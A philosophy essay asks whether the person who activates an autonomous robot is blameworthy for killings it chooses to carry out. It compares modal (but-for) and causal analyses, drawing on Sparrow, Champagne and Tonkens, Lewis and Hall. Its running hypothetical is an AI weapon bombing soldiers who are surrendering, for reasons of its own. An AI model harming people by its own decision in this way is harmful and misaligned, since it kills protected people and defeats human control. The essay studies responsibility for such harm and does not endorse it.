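# Blame for switching on an autonomous robot: modal and causal analyses

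## The question and the ideas it needs

Philosophers who study responsibility for autonomous robots ask who, if anyone, is to blame when a machine harms people by its own decision. One candidate is the activator, the person who switches the robot on. The activator didn't choose the harm and couldn't reliably have predicted it, but the robot would have done nothing if nobody had switched it on. The question is whether that is enough to make the activator blameworthy, or whether the activator must also have helped to cause the harm.

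### The surrendering soldiers

The usual starting case comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. An airborne weapon directed by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The weapon made no targeting error, its orders were not confused, and it knew the situation and the likely results. It also had reasons of a sort. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or meant to frighten the soldiers looking on, or wanted to avenge other robots. None of these reasons justifies the bombing, and a human who did the same would face a war crimes charge. The case raises the question of whom a court should try.

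Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, if only because the relatives of the dead have a right to know who that is and what their reasons were. He considers three candidates and rejects them all.

Blaming the programmers is fair if they were negligent, but the case can arise without negligence. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on that risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience will make choices that its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

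The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for blame. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and bears the responsibility when one does. Sparrow grants that this comparison might be close enough if "autonomous" only meant "hard to predict", but he thinks it means more. Armies want smart weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably than dumb ones, so unpredictability can't be the whole difference. The new weapon also picks its own targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. Blaming the officer for the killing would then mean blaming someone for a decision they didn't control. This step matters most for the activator, and it depends on an idea of what the weapon "could" do that Sparrow admits he leaves somewhat mysterious.

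The last candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow ties responsibility to punishment, arguing that calling a thing guilty makes no sense if nobody can imagine punishing it. A court could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or scrap it, but he assumes that this would be punishment only if it made the robot suffer in a way that would leave people feeling they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. A machine that did would be a full moral person, and there would be little point in sending it to die in a soldier's place. He concedes in a note that punishment aimed at reform might not require suffering, so this step depends on the theory of punishment he assumes.

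Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child in combat makes real decisions that no commander controls, yet is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will also make decisions that no commander controls without being able to bear full responsibility for them. He concludes that using them would be unethical, because it would wrong either the victims, if nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or the officer who is punished for something outside their control.

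Sparrow's argument against blaming the officer relies on the general claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. In another note he calls this an oversimplification. People can share responsibility for an outcome by creating the circumstances in which someone acts, or by assisting. Switching on a robot seems to do one or the other. So his argument shows at most that the activator isn't the author of the killing. The activator could still share responsibility for it, as an accomplice can for a crime without being its author.

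### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) had already named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary machines, arguing that people who operate a device as its maker intended signal that they accept responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Operators are responsible because they have control. They know from the instructions, whether written or just understood, how the device will react, so they can decide what happens.

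Learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually minimize overall waiting time, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias defines the responsibility gap as the growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to take responsibility for.

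A survey article, *Responsibility Gaps*, reports a tighter definition, on which a gap occurs when something with only minimal agency does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The agency condition excludes floods and landslides. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist, for instance because somebody can still owe the victims an explanation even when nobody deserves blame.

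The later debate assumes a far more capable machine than the elevator. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) restrict the problem to a robot that makes its own choices, including choices about its goals, but can't feel pain or pleasure. Both conditions are necessary. If the robot weren't autonomous, some human would be responsible in the ordinary way, say for having programmed or activated it. If it could suffer, a court could punish it. Replying that engineers should build more obedient machines doesn't address the problem, which arises only for machines that make their own choices.

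Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, writes that nobody has yet built a robot of this kind. He uses "autonomy" in a strict sense, close to free will, and a machine could be very capable and hard to predict without having it. The stipulated robot is best read as a test case that removes human control over the killing as completely as possible, so any blame that still falls on the activator must be based on something other than that control.

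### What blame usually requires

Causing a harm is different from deserving blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. It's doubtful that they deserve blame for the explosion. According to the same encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of responsibility share three conditions: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. For a person who switches on a robot, it helps to divide the conditions slightly differently, into a causal link, control, knowledge and fault.

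The causal link is the person's actual contribution to the harm. Control can mean control over one's own act or over its consequences, and the activator has plenty of control over the act but very little over its consequences. Knowledge covers what the person foresaw or should have foreseen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats knowledge as separate from control, at least initially, though some philosophers combine the two. The activator has a weaker claim to ignorance than the person who unwittingly sets off the explosion, because anyone who switches on an autonomous robot knows that it might do something terrible, even if they can't know what or to whom.

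Fault is wrongful conduct that is neither justified nor excused. An ambulance driver who runs a red light to save a patient has a justification, and a driver who runs one during a first, unforeseeable seizure has an excuse. Fault also has to match the harm. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, in which the harm that occurred must be of the same sort as the harm the conduct made likely. A man who leaves a loaded gun on a high shelf is at fault because somebody may get shot, but if the gun falls and breaks a visitor's toe, that fault doesn't match the injury.

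Carolina Sartorio combines several of these ideas in one principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a person is responsible for X, X causes Y, and the person meets the knowledge condition, then the person is also responsible for Y. Here, X is switching on the robot and Y is the killing. The activator is plainly responsible for X, assuming nobody forced them. The knowledge condition is arguable, for the reason just given. The hardest part is "X causes Y", because the robot's own decision comes between the switch and the killing. A modal analysis would replace "X causes Y" with something like "Y would not have happened without X".

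A parallel principle for blame, as opposed to responsibility in general, adds that the person must meet the conditions in a blameworthy way. Under this principle, someone who activates a robot without any fault may escape blame even if switching it on caused the killing. Philosophers dispute whether blame always requires fault.

Blame is also easy to confuse with answerability and liability to punishment. Suppose a guest ignores the sign on a garden gate and leaves it open, and the owner's dog runs out and knocks down a cyclist. The guest was careless and is blameworthy. The owner did nothing wrong, but it's her dog, so she is answerable and owes the cyclist an explanation and probably an apology. If the town fines the registered owner of any loose dog, whatever the circumstances, she is also liable to punishment, while the guest may not be fined at all. A person can have any one of these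 kinds of responsibility without the others. So a convincing argument that activators should explain themselves, or that the law should punish them, wouldn't show that they deserve moral blame.

### A switch and a lamp

The sentence "the killing would not have happened without the activator" is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. One event depends counterfactually on another if it would not have happened had the other not happened. Suppose Anna presses a wall switch and a lamp lights, and the lamp would have stayed dark if she hadn't pressed it. The lamp's lighting then depends counterfactually on her pressing the switch.

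Nobody can observe the evening on which Anna left the switch alone, so it isn't obvious what makes such a claim true. Philosophers usually answer in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. On David Lewis's 1973 account, a world is closer to the actual one the more similar it is overall. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer than any world with A but without C. (It is also trivially true when A is impossible.) In the relevant worlds for the lamp, Anna leaves the switch alone and everything else stays as much as possible as it was, with the same wiring, the same bulb and nobody else reaching for the switch, so the lamp is dark. Worlds where a freak spark jumps the gap in the circuit and lights the lamp differ from the actual world more than they have to, so they don't affect the answer.

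Philosophers call claims of this kind "modal", along with claims about what is possible and what is necessary. A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. Pressing the switch isn't sufficient for light, because the lamp also needs power and a working bulb. It also isn't necessary in every possible world, given the freak spark, but it was necessary in the circumstances. Lawyers use the but-for test to check for this weaker kind of necessity. An act is a but-for condition of a result if the result would not have happened without the act.

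Many things pass this test. Anna's lamp would also have stayed dark if the electrician had not wired the house (assuming that nobody else would have done so) or if the crew at the power station had not done their work. An act can pass the test by helping to produce a result or merely by removing something that was preventing it. Theories of causation differ on whether acts of the second kind are causes.

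In the next case, a person switches on an autonomous robot instead of a lamp, and it kills someone. The activator has vouched for the robot, which means publicly agreeing beforehand to answer for whatever it does, as Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" proposal requires. Nobody else would have switched it on, so the activation is a but-for condition of the killing. But it is far from sufficient, because the same robot, activated in the same way, could have decided to harm nobody.

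In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) suggest that when someone switches on an autonomous robot that then kills, philosophers could analyze that person's blameworthiness modally instead of causally. On the modal analysis, the activator is to blame because the killing would not have happened if they had not switched the robot on. On the causal analysis, the activator is to blame only to the extent that switching the robot on helped cause the killing.

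## The person who vouches for the robot and switches it on

The modal analysis was a late addition to the blank check proposal. Champagne and Tonkens began with the view that blame doesn't require a causal link. They held that an agreement tied a person to the robot's acts, regardless of what would have happened without that person.

### From an agreement to a switch

In the first version, published online in 2013 and in print in 2015, Champagne and Tonkens had in mind someone of high rank, such as a president or a general. As a condition of holding office, this person agrees to take the blame for whatever the army's autonomous robots do. They call the resulting tie between the president and the robots' acts a "noncausal imputation", and compare it to the tie between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists only because English speakers go along with it. They admit that a crowd creates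 a similar tie when it turns on a scapegoat, but the crowd picks its scapegoat arbitrarily, whereas the president gives informed consent in return for the prestige of the office. They also point to the captain of a ship, who takes the blame for the officers' misconduct even if nobody can trace a causal chain back to the captain.

One objection is that people deserve blame only for their own acts, or for acts to which they have at least some link that doesn't depend on anybody's agreement. Champagne and Tonkens anticipated this objection and replied that nobody has to accept the requirement, and that automated warfare might be a good place to give it up.

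Switching the robot on hardly mattered in this version, because the president could vouch for it while soldiers deployed it. By 2021, the emphasis had shifted to the person who switched it on. In *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, Champagne still described the blank check as separating the causal from the moral, but this person now had to suffer for the robot's violence.

The same commentary contains a reason to want more than an agreement. Champagne imagines that officials in China wrongly accuse a tourist of spying. State television broadcasts the story and over a billion people blame the tourist, who still has no idea where the secret briefcase is. Holding someone responsible, he concludes, doesn't make them responsible. Correct blame has to fit facts that hold whatever anybody thinks. This is hard to reconcile with a tie that exists only because people agreed to it. A but-for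 condition would help, because no agreement can change whether the killing would have happened without the activator. Champagne doesn't draw this connection, but it may be part of why a modal analysis looked attractive two years later.

Champagne and Tonkens had earlier given up the causal requirement altogether, but in 2023 they used Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's version of it, on which an agent deserves blame only if the agent's decision or action is causally connected to the effects. They wrote that the blank check weakens this condition by counting the mere activation of a robot as a connection. In the next paragraph, they suggested analyzing the activator's blameworthiness "modally instead of causally".

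They didn't settle on one of these views. Elsewhere in the same paper they say the robot is causally responsible for its acts and the voucher morally responsible, with no other connection between what the robot did and what the voucher did or wanted. Near the end they say the blank check weakens the causal condition to "a mere vouching", and don't mention activation. In 2025 Champagne sounded more like the first paper again. He wrote that an autonomous robot's acts are causally uncoupled from its origin, so its developers can justifiably excuse themselves once it is loose, and society therefore has to demand answerability beforehand from the people who release it. The modal option is worth working out because it would let the authors keep a factual link between activator and killing without calling it a cause.

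### The argument step by step

The 2023 passage is only a few sentences long. If the activator and the person who vouches are the same, as the authors assume there, it comes to something like this:

1. Nobody switches on an autonomous robot unless someone has willingly vouched for it.
2. An autonomous robot that nobody has switched on does nothing.
3. So if the activator had not willingly vouched, the robot would not have killed anyone.
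4. The activator vouched before any harm had occurred, knowing that the robot might do harm.
5. If someone willingly does a thing, knowing that it might lead to harm, and the harm would not have happened otherwise, then that person is to blame for the harm, whether or not they caused it.
6. So the activator is to blame for the killing.

Champagne and Tonkens never state step 5, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it or something close to it. Their own conclusion is also a matter of degree, since they say that "quite a bit of blame" falls on the person who pushed the button. They support it with the philosopher Sara Bernstein's remark that responsibility depends partly on how much a person causally contributed. This is odd support, because they have just proposed to leave causation out.

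Step 3 holds as long as nobody else would have vouched if the activator had refused. Chaining two counterfactuals can fail on Lewis's account, because the closest worlds where the first "if" clause is true may not be among the closest worlds where the second one is. The chain works here because a robot that is switched off does nothing in any world worth considering, however distant. But step 3 covers only the killing that the robot did. If the army would have shelled the surrendering soldiers anyway, they would still have died, though not by the robot's decision.

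Most of the difficulty is in step 5. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, gives a similar argument without the modal vocabulary. In an automated car factory, a human's only job is to press a start button at the beginning of each production cycle. When everything goes to plan, Calderonio thinks it reasonable to hold the human responsible for the finished car, because the factory would not have produced it without the button press. In another cycle, the robots find that a part is missing and, instead of stopping, redesign the car to work without it. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the human entirely responsible for this car, especially if it is faulty or somebody gets hurt, because the human could neither foresee nor control what the robots did.

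But pressing the button was as necessary for the redesigned car as for the normal one. If necessity had made the human responsible for the normal car, it should have done the same for the redesigned one. The cases differ in foresight and control. The activator of an autonomous robot also lacks control over what follows, and differs from the factory worker mainly because she knows in advance that the robot will make its own decisions. Without this knowledge, which is included in step 4, the argument would leave Calderonio's doubt unanswered.

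Champagne and Tonkens also supply a counterexample to step 5. A parent hires a neighbor to babysit, the neighbor promises to be good, and the neighbor kills the child. The child would have lived if the parent had hired someone else, and every parent knows that a sitter might be dangerous. Still, nobody would try the parent for murder, although the parent may be to blame for trusting the wrong person. Champagne and Tonkens say the robot case is different because a robot, unlike the neighbor, can't feel the effects of a trial.

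If they're right, step 5 must also require that nobody who did the harm is a fit target for punishment. This would be a strange condition on blame, because whether the robot can feel pain makes no difference to what the activator did or knew, or to what would have happened if she had stayed at home. It may well determine whom it makes sense to punish, but it's much harder to see how it could determine what the activator deserves.

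### Three modal claims

The 2023 paper contains three different claims about what would or could have happened. They are that the killing would not have happened without the vouching (dependence), that the vouching made the killing possible (possibility), and that the activator knew the robot could do harm (foresight). All three are modal in the broad sense, but they can't all replace "X causes Y" in an account of blame.

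The dependence claim can be true only if the robot actually kills someone. Suppose it spends ten years carrying boxes and never hurts anyone. The claims about possibility and foresight would still be true, because the activator made a killing possible and knew that she was doing so. Yet Champagne and Tonkens don't think she would be to blame. They say that vouching makes a person answerable, but that she is to blame only once the robot does something bad. So possibility and foresight can't be enough for blame over a killing. They could support a different charge, that the activator took a risk she shouldn't have taken, but that charge would be just as true if the robot had behaved perfectly. Champagne and Tonkens accept that making blame depend on the outcome brings in an element of luck.

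They say most about foresight. They call the danger from an autonomous robot a "known unknown", as opposed to an accident that nobody had reason to expect, and they think it opens the activator to charges such as negligence and callousness. They include kinds of harm that nobody has seen before, which they regard as part of the risk the activator accepts. But foresight is a fact about the activator's mind, not a link between her act and the killing. Causal accounts usually require foresight too, so adding it to dependence doesn't by itself depart from the causal analysis.

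Champagne had used the word "modal" once before in this debate, in his 2021 commentary, but for something else. There he discusses a woman in Quebec who worked as a nurse for twenty years, including in the operating room, without any evidence of a nursing degree. The president of the province's nursing order called the case very serious because she *could* have done things with serious consequences for patients. Champagne calls this a "weaker modal idiom" and thinks people resort to it when they have no evidence that she was incompetent but still want to say that she wasn't a real nurse.

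The claim that the woman posing as a nurse could have harmed patients is about possibility. No patient in the story was injured, so there is no injury that could have depended on what she did. The claim supports a complaint about what she was, and perhaps about the risk she posed, but it couldn't support blaming her for a death. It also does little to single her out, because a licensed nurse could have harmed patients too. Explaining what was wrong with the impostor in particular requires a further claim, such as that training makes such harm less likely. Similarly, many people make it possible for a robot to kill, so that fact alone doesn't single out the person who switches it on.

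### Taking the blame afterwards

Champagne and Tonkens use the dependence claim to argue against accepting blame only after the harm. They classify the ways of making a human answer for a robot by who starts the process and when. In a "blank check", a person volunteers to take the blame before any harm occurs. Others could also impose the blame, which Champagne and Tonkens call framing if it happens before the harm and scapegoating if it happens after. They reject both because the choice of whom to blame is arbitrary. They also reject pretending that the robot cares about being punished. The remaining alternative to the blank check is the "martyr", who volunteers after the harm.

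Enoch (2012) defends this option in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, arguing that people can make themselves responsible, by an act of will, for something they weren't responsible for before. In an example that Champagne and Tonkens quote, a teenager commits a crime although his parents raised him reasonably well. A parent who said only that the crime wasn't their act would be making a moral mistake. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the parent already has a connection to this particular teenager, whereas an autonomous robot has no parents, so it isn't clear who should step forward. A random stranger who insisted on answering for the teenager would seem intrusive. They add that a Hollywood celebrity can't ask to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur.

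They then argue counterfactually that, under the blank check rule, if nobody had vouched for the robot, it would have stayed off and the killings would not have happened. Without the martyr's late acceptance, the killings would still have happened.

This counterfactual is true, but it counts only against the celebrity, who never touched the robot, and not against an activator who accepts blame late. Suppose Ruth switches on a robot without vouching for it, the robot kills a man, and Ruth publicly accepts the blame the next morning. The man's death doesn't depend on her statement, but it does depend on her switching the robot on. So if dependence is what makes people blameworthy, Ruth is blameworthy, and the timing of her statement is irrelevant. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, whom Champagne and Tonkens are answering here, allows late acceptance only from people who were involved in developing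 or using the system, so his view already excludes celebrities.

Accepting blame early doesn't guarantee that the killing depends on it either. If Ruth vouches for a robot on Monday, but her colleagues will switch it on the next day whatever she says, the robot would have killed even if she hadn't vouched, just as with the martyr. The killing depends on vouching because of the rule that nobody may press the switch until someone has vouched.

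Champagne and Tonkens draw a conclusion about deterrence from the counterfactual. If the robot stays off until someone accepts the risk of punishment, that person has a reason to test it thoroughly or leave it in storage. After a killing, it is too late to deter anyone from it, and perhaps nobody will volunteer to take the blame. This is a good argument for having the rule, but it doesn't show that a person who complied with the rule and was unlucky deserves blame.

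### Pressing, vouching and being willing

The 2023 paper opens with two versions of a story in which a robot goes on a killing spree and a mob blames you for it. In one version you had nothing to do with the robot, and the blame is outrageous. In the other you switched it on, after publicly agreeing to answer for it, and the blame seems far more justified. Champagne and Tonkens present this as one modification, but it changes at least two things, since you both switched the robot on and vouched for it. You also did both willingly. To find out which of these makes the blame more justified, we would have to vary them separately.

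When Ruth presses the switch without vouching for the robot, in a country where no rule forbids it, the killing depends on her pressing the switch just as it would have if she had vouched first. Wood (2024) says that when armies deploy weapons they call autonomous, some people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision and for everything that follows from it. By that standard, Ruth is responsible whether or not she vouches.

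Champagne and Tonkens can't easily agree. They hold that a community can justly blame only people who voluntarily made themselves answerable beforehand. But they also say that no decent community should permit "press and runs", and they compare people who activate robots to the owner of a pit bull, who may have kept it on a leash or recklessly let it loose. Perhaps they would say that Ruth is to blame for not vouching but not for the killing. Then she would have less to answer for than a colleague who did everything the same and also vouched. I doubt anyone would want this result, and the natural way to avoid it is to admit that vouching isn't necessary for blame.

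In Champagne and Tonkens's standard 2013 arrangement, a president signs for the robot and soldiers deploy it. If the army enforces the rule that a robot can't be deployed without a signature, the killing depends on both the president's signature and the soldier's act, so a modal analysis treats the two alike. Champagne and Tonkens distinguish them by suggesting that soldiers be allowed to put on record that they are following orders unwillingly and accept no responsibility for the outcome. Only the president has then consented to take responsibility.

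Whether the president is guilty of anything is a separate question. Hannah Arendt, replying to Joel Feinberg in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), agrees that people can be liable for things they haven't done, but denies that anyone can be guilty of what happened without their active participation. The president's signature looks like participation if it unlocks the robot, but otherwise the case looks more like Arendt's liability. The 2023 paper avoids the problem by assuming that the person who vouches for the robot also switches it on.

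Suppose someone holds a gun to Ruth's head until she signs and presses. Champagne and Tonkens said in 2013 that a coerced signer would not be liable, and that the coercer arguably would be. Their 2023 wording fits this verdict, because they write that things would have gone differently if nobody had *willingly* vouched. Ruth didn't willingly vouch and the robot killed anyway, so step 3 of the argument is false in her case. But the wording gives the right result only because it includes willingness in the description of the act. The killing depends on her signature and her pressing just as much as it would if nobody had coerced her.

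Finally, suppose that the rule exists on paper but everyone ignores it. Ruth fills in the form, but she and her colleagues would have started the robot without it. The killing no longer depends on the vouching, so step 1 is false and the argument fails, although Ruth consented as fully as anyone could. Champagne and Tonkens write that vouching "must be" a necessary condition of any activation. That "must" expresses what a community ought to require, which doesn't guarantee that the robot would have stayed off without the vouching.

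In all these cases, the killing depends on somebody pressing the switch, but whether it also depends on the vouching varies with how strictly people enforce a rule. A modal analysis therefore works better if it starts from the pressing. If the vouching matters at all, it must matter for some other reason.

### Everyone else who was necessary

Pressing the switch is one of many but-for conditions of the killing. The robot would not have killed anyone if financiers hadn't paid for it, if engineers hadn't designed it, or if the activator's parents had never met, assuming in this last case that nobody else would have pressed the switch. Requiring foresight excludes the parents, who didn't know they were contributing to a robot, but not the engineers, who may understand the danger better than the activator does.

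Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that many people were necessary and none of them sufficient. They reply that the activator "caps off" the list, because a financier, a software engineer, a roboticist and an assembly line don't produce a functioning robot until someone flips the switch. They think this also avoids the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a harm that nobody can say who should answer for it.

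But the switch is equally useless without the engineers, and the last necessary act is no more necessary than the earlier ones. The activator's act isn't always the last, either. The surrendering soldiers left their positions after somebody had launched the weapon, and it would not have bombed them on that road if they had stayed put. Obviously this doesn't make them blameworthy. Champagne and Tonkens presumably mean the last human act before the robot can run by itself, which is more plausible, since the activator can look at the finished machine and still refuse to switch it on.

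The person who completes the causal chain may not be the one most to blame. If engineers deliver a robot with its switch already on, and it starts up when a finance clerk approves a routine payment for the software license, the clerk has completed the chain. But if the clerk knew nothing about the robot, few people would blame them more than the engineer who arranged things this way. Completing the chain seems to matter when the person knows what they are completing and has a real choice about it, and an engineer a step or two earlier may have had both that knowledge and that choice.

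The other half of the reply is that the activator consented. Consent does narrow the blame to one person, or to however many vouched. It also matches the authors' verdicts better than necessity does. They excuse the coerced signer and the unwilling soldier, even though both were necessary, and they think it unjust to blame anyone who hasn't vouched. Consent determines who is blamed in these cases, and necessity makes no difference.

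Consent without necessity gives worse results, though. Suppose a senior politician publicly vouches for a robot that she has never seen and that its owners will switch on regardless. The 2013 definition lets a person of high enough military or political standing take responsibility even without any causal link besides the agreement, and the 2023 paper calls vouching visibly and in advance sufficient. It does set limits. For example, nobody can vouch for the Pope, because he is already responsible for his own actions, but that limit doesn't apply to a robot that can't bear responsibility. Blaming this politician for the killing, even though she vouched in advance, would seem about as hollow as jailing the celebrity for Darfur.

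The most defensible version of the proposal therefore uses both conditions. Necessity rules out bystanders, even those eager to take the blame, and consent picks someone from the many people who remain. The consent also has some substance, because the activator could have prevented the killing by refusing. But this version no longer blames the activator simply because the killing would not have happened without her, since the same is true of the engineers. Kiener objects, in a passage that Champagne and Tonkens quote, that declaring oneself open to blame can't make a faultless person blameworthy. If he is right, vouching can settle who has to answer to the victims' families, but the activator is to blame only if she was at fault, for example by switching the robot on recklessly.

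## A gun trigger and an escort pilot: is making something possible a way of causing it?

Champagne and Tonkens suggest analyzing the activator's blame "modally instead of causally", which assumes that the two analyses differ. But on one of the best-known theories of causation, the activation caused the killing if the killing would not have happened without it. On that theory, the modal analysis is a causal analysis in different words.

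### Lewis's theory of causation

David Lewis built the theory on his account of counterfactuals. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) says that if two events both happen, the first is a cause of the second if the second depends counterfactually on it, meaning that the second would not have happened without the first. The first can also be a cause without this direct dependence if a chain of events connects the two and each event depends on the one before. This holds even if the last event would have happened without the first, as it might if a second person had been ready to press the switch.

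The theory covers only distinct events, which Lewis defines as events that aren't identical and have no part in common. Without this condition, the first movement of a symphony would count as a cause of the whole performance, because the performance would not have taken place without it. Switching on a robot and the robot's killing someone next week are clearly distinct, so if the killing depends on the activation, the activation is a cause of it. The robot's decision in between is a further cause and doesn't stop the activation from being one.

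This is only limited help to the robot's victims. Lewis wanted a broad notion of cause that doesn't rank some causes above others. People often pick out one cause as "the" cause because it was unusual, or under human control, or wicked, and he says he has nothing to offer on how they choose. In his sense, the engineers, the financiers and everyone else who was necessary for the killing also caused it. Causation in this sense is also all-or-nothing, so his theory implies that switching the robot on contributed to the killing, but not how much. On the causal analysis, the amount of blame depends on how much it contributed.

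Lewis restricted his analysis to worlds with deterministic laws, but he thought an advantage of the counterfactual approach was that it lets undetermined events have causes. Although he doubted that his own version could handle every kind of indeterminism, a robot whose autonomy is close to free will looks like one of the easier cases. Even if nothing that happened before its decision settled what it would decide, it could not have decided anything while switched off.

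The same paper defines control in a way that separates it from causing. Someone controls an outcome only if the outcome depends on what they do, over a fairly wide range of alternatives, and what they do depends on which outcome they want. The activator can choose only whether to switch the robot on. It kills nobody if she leaves it off, but once it is on, her wishes make no difference to whether it bombs the surrendering soldiers, guards them or flies home. On Lewis's theory, then, she causes a killing that she doesn't control.

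### Billy shoots down an enemy fighter

Some philosophers think Lewis's theory conflates two relations that are both called causation. Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), argues for this with a story about three pilots. Suzy is flying a bomber toward an enemy target, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy spots an enemy fighter and shoots it down, hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never notices. She bombs the target as planned. If Billy hadn't fired, the enemy pilot would have shot Suzy down and the bombing wouldn't have happened.

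Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, so on Lewis's theory the shot is one of its causes. When Hall informally asked people about the case, their answers varied a lot, so he argues from general principles about causation instead. He finds that counting Billy's shot as a cause would violate three of them.

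One principle is that an unbroken series of events in space and time connects a cause to its effect. Nothing passes from Billy's guns to Suzy's plane. If his shot caused the bombing, it acted at a distance, even though the physics of the story is ordinary. A defender of Lewis could try to fill the gap with the enemy pilot's omissions, such as his failure to approach Suzy and fire. Hall replies that if these omissions have a location at all, it is where the enemy would have flown, which needn't be on Suzy's actual route.

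Hall also holds that whether one thing causes another should depend on the process between them and the laws of nature, not on what else is happening nearby. Suppose the enemy pilot was waiting for orders from his base and would have been told to attack the nearest target. Then the bombing depends on Billy's shot. But if his base was about to call him home, he was no threat to Suzy, and the bombing would have happened without the shot. The shot, the burning fighter and Suzy's flight can be exactly the same in both versions.

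The remaining principle is transitivity: if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. The enemy pilot's alarm clock woke him in time to go on patrol. If it hadn't rung, he would not have been there for Billy to shoot down. Billy's shot therefore depends on the alarm, and the bombing depends on Billy's shot. By transitivity, the alarm caused the bombing. That's absurd, because the alarm's only effect on the bombing was to create a threat to it, which Billy then removed.

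Hall divides causation into two kinds, dependence and production, so that he can keep the principles and still count dependence as causation. Dependence is counterfactual dependence between distinct events. Production is bringing something about through a connected process, and it obeys all three principles. Suzy produces the bombing, while Billy enables it. Hall suspects that production is the more central notion, because nobody hesitates to call a producer a cause, but many people hesitate to call Billy one.

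Dependence is the better guide to decisions, however. Suppose a team is sure to win if a poor player stays on the bench and will probably lose if he plays. He could help produce a victory only by playing, but if he cares only about the team winning, he should stay on the bench.

Given this distinction, "modally instead of causally" can express a real contrast if "causally" means "by production". On the modal analysis, the activator would then be to blame because the killing depended on her act, whether or not her act produced it. Hall wouldn't put it that way, since he counts dependence as causation too. But he treats Billy as partly responsible for the mission's success, which gives the modal analysis some support.

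### Inside the gun

Shooting is a poor example of production, which counts against reserving serious blame for producers. Doing so may seem natural because murderers stab, strangle and shoot, while people like Billy only clear the way.

In a cocked gun, a catch called the sear holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, and the spring drives the striker into the cartridge, using energy stored when somebody cocked the gun. The finger supplies none of the force that drives the striker or the bullet. It prevents the sear from preventing the shot, just as Billy prevents the enemy from preventing the bombing.

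In *Causation by Disconnection*, Schaffer (2000) uses cases like this to argue that some causes have no physical connection to their effects, so theories that require one can't be right about causation in general. He thinks theories that treat causes as conditions of their effects can handle these cases, as can hybrids of the two approaches.

Disconnection is also very common. The finger on the trigger moves because a muscle contracts, and a muscle contracts when calcium shifts a protein that was stopping the muscle's filaments from gripping each other. If removing a block in this way never counted as causing what follows, hardly anyone would ever produce anything by moving their body.

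In *Turning Negative Causation Back to Positive*, Fazekas and Kampis think it too hasty to abandon the view that causation requires a physical connection over such cases, and they offer two frameworks for resisting conclusions like Schaffer's. Who is right may not matter much for blame. If pulling a trigger produces a death in some wider sense, then a person can produce something by removing an obstacle. If it doesn't, then people can be fully to blame for deaths they didn't produce, because gunmen are. Either way, an activator can't escape blame merely by pointing out that her switch removed an obstacle.

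Schaffer's point doesn't make Billy as responsible for the bombing as Suzy. The gunman chooses the victim, aims and expects the victim to die, while the spring makes no choices. Billy doesn't choose Suzy's target or fly her plane. Like the gunman, the robot's activator sets a machine going, but like Billy, she doesn't choose the target herself. Whether her switch works like a trigger is a separate question.

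### Two robots with the same switch

Imagine two robots that look identical and run the same software. In the pulse robot, pressing the button squeezes a crystal, as in some gas lighters, and the resulting electric pulse starts the processor. In the block robot, a spring pushes a metal contact toward the battery, but a small block holds it back. Pressing the button lifts the block, so the contact closes and the processor starts. Ruth switches on the pulse robot and Omar switches on the block robot. Each robot flies off and, a week later, decides to bomb a column of surrendering soldiers.

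Both bombings depend on someone pressing a button, and Ruth and Omar had the same alternatives and the same knowledge. But a physical process runs from Ruth's finger into her robot's processor, and there is no such process in Omar's case. If blame required production in the strict sense, Ruth could be to blame for the killing but Omar could not.

This is hard to believe. Still, the fact that neither of them knew about the wiring doesn't prove that it is irrelevant to blame. Many people blame a careless driver more if a child happens to be in the road, even though the driver didn't know about the child. If they are right, blame can depend on facts that the person didn't know.

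A better test is one in which everybody knows about the switches. Suppose an army learns that activators are to blame only if their robots have pulse switches, and has a mechanic replace every pulse switch with a block that costs a few dollars. The robots behave as before, the activators take the same risks and just as many people die. It would be ridiculous if the replacement made the activators innocent. Similarly, in a double-action revolver, one pull of the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it, so the shooter's finger supplies the energy for the blow that fires the cartridge. Nobody thinks that a murderer who shoots this way is worse than one who cocked the gun beforehand.

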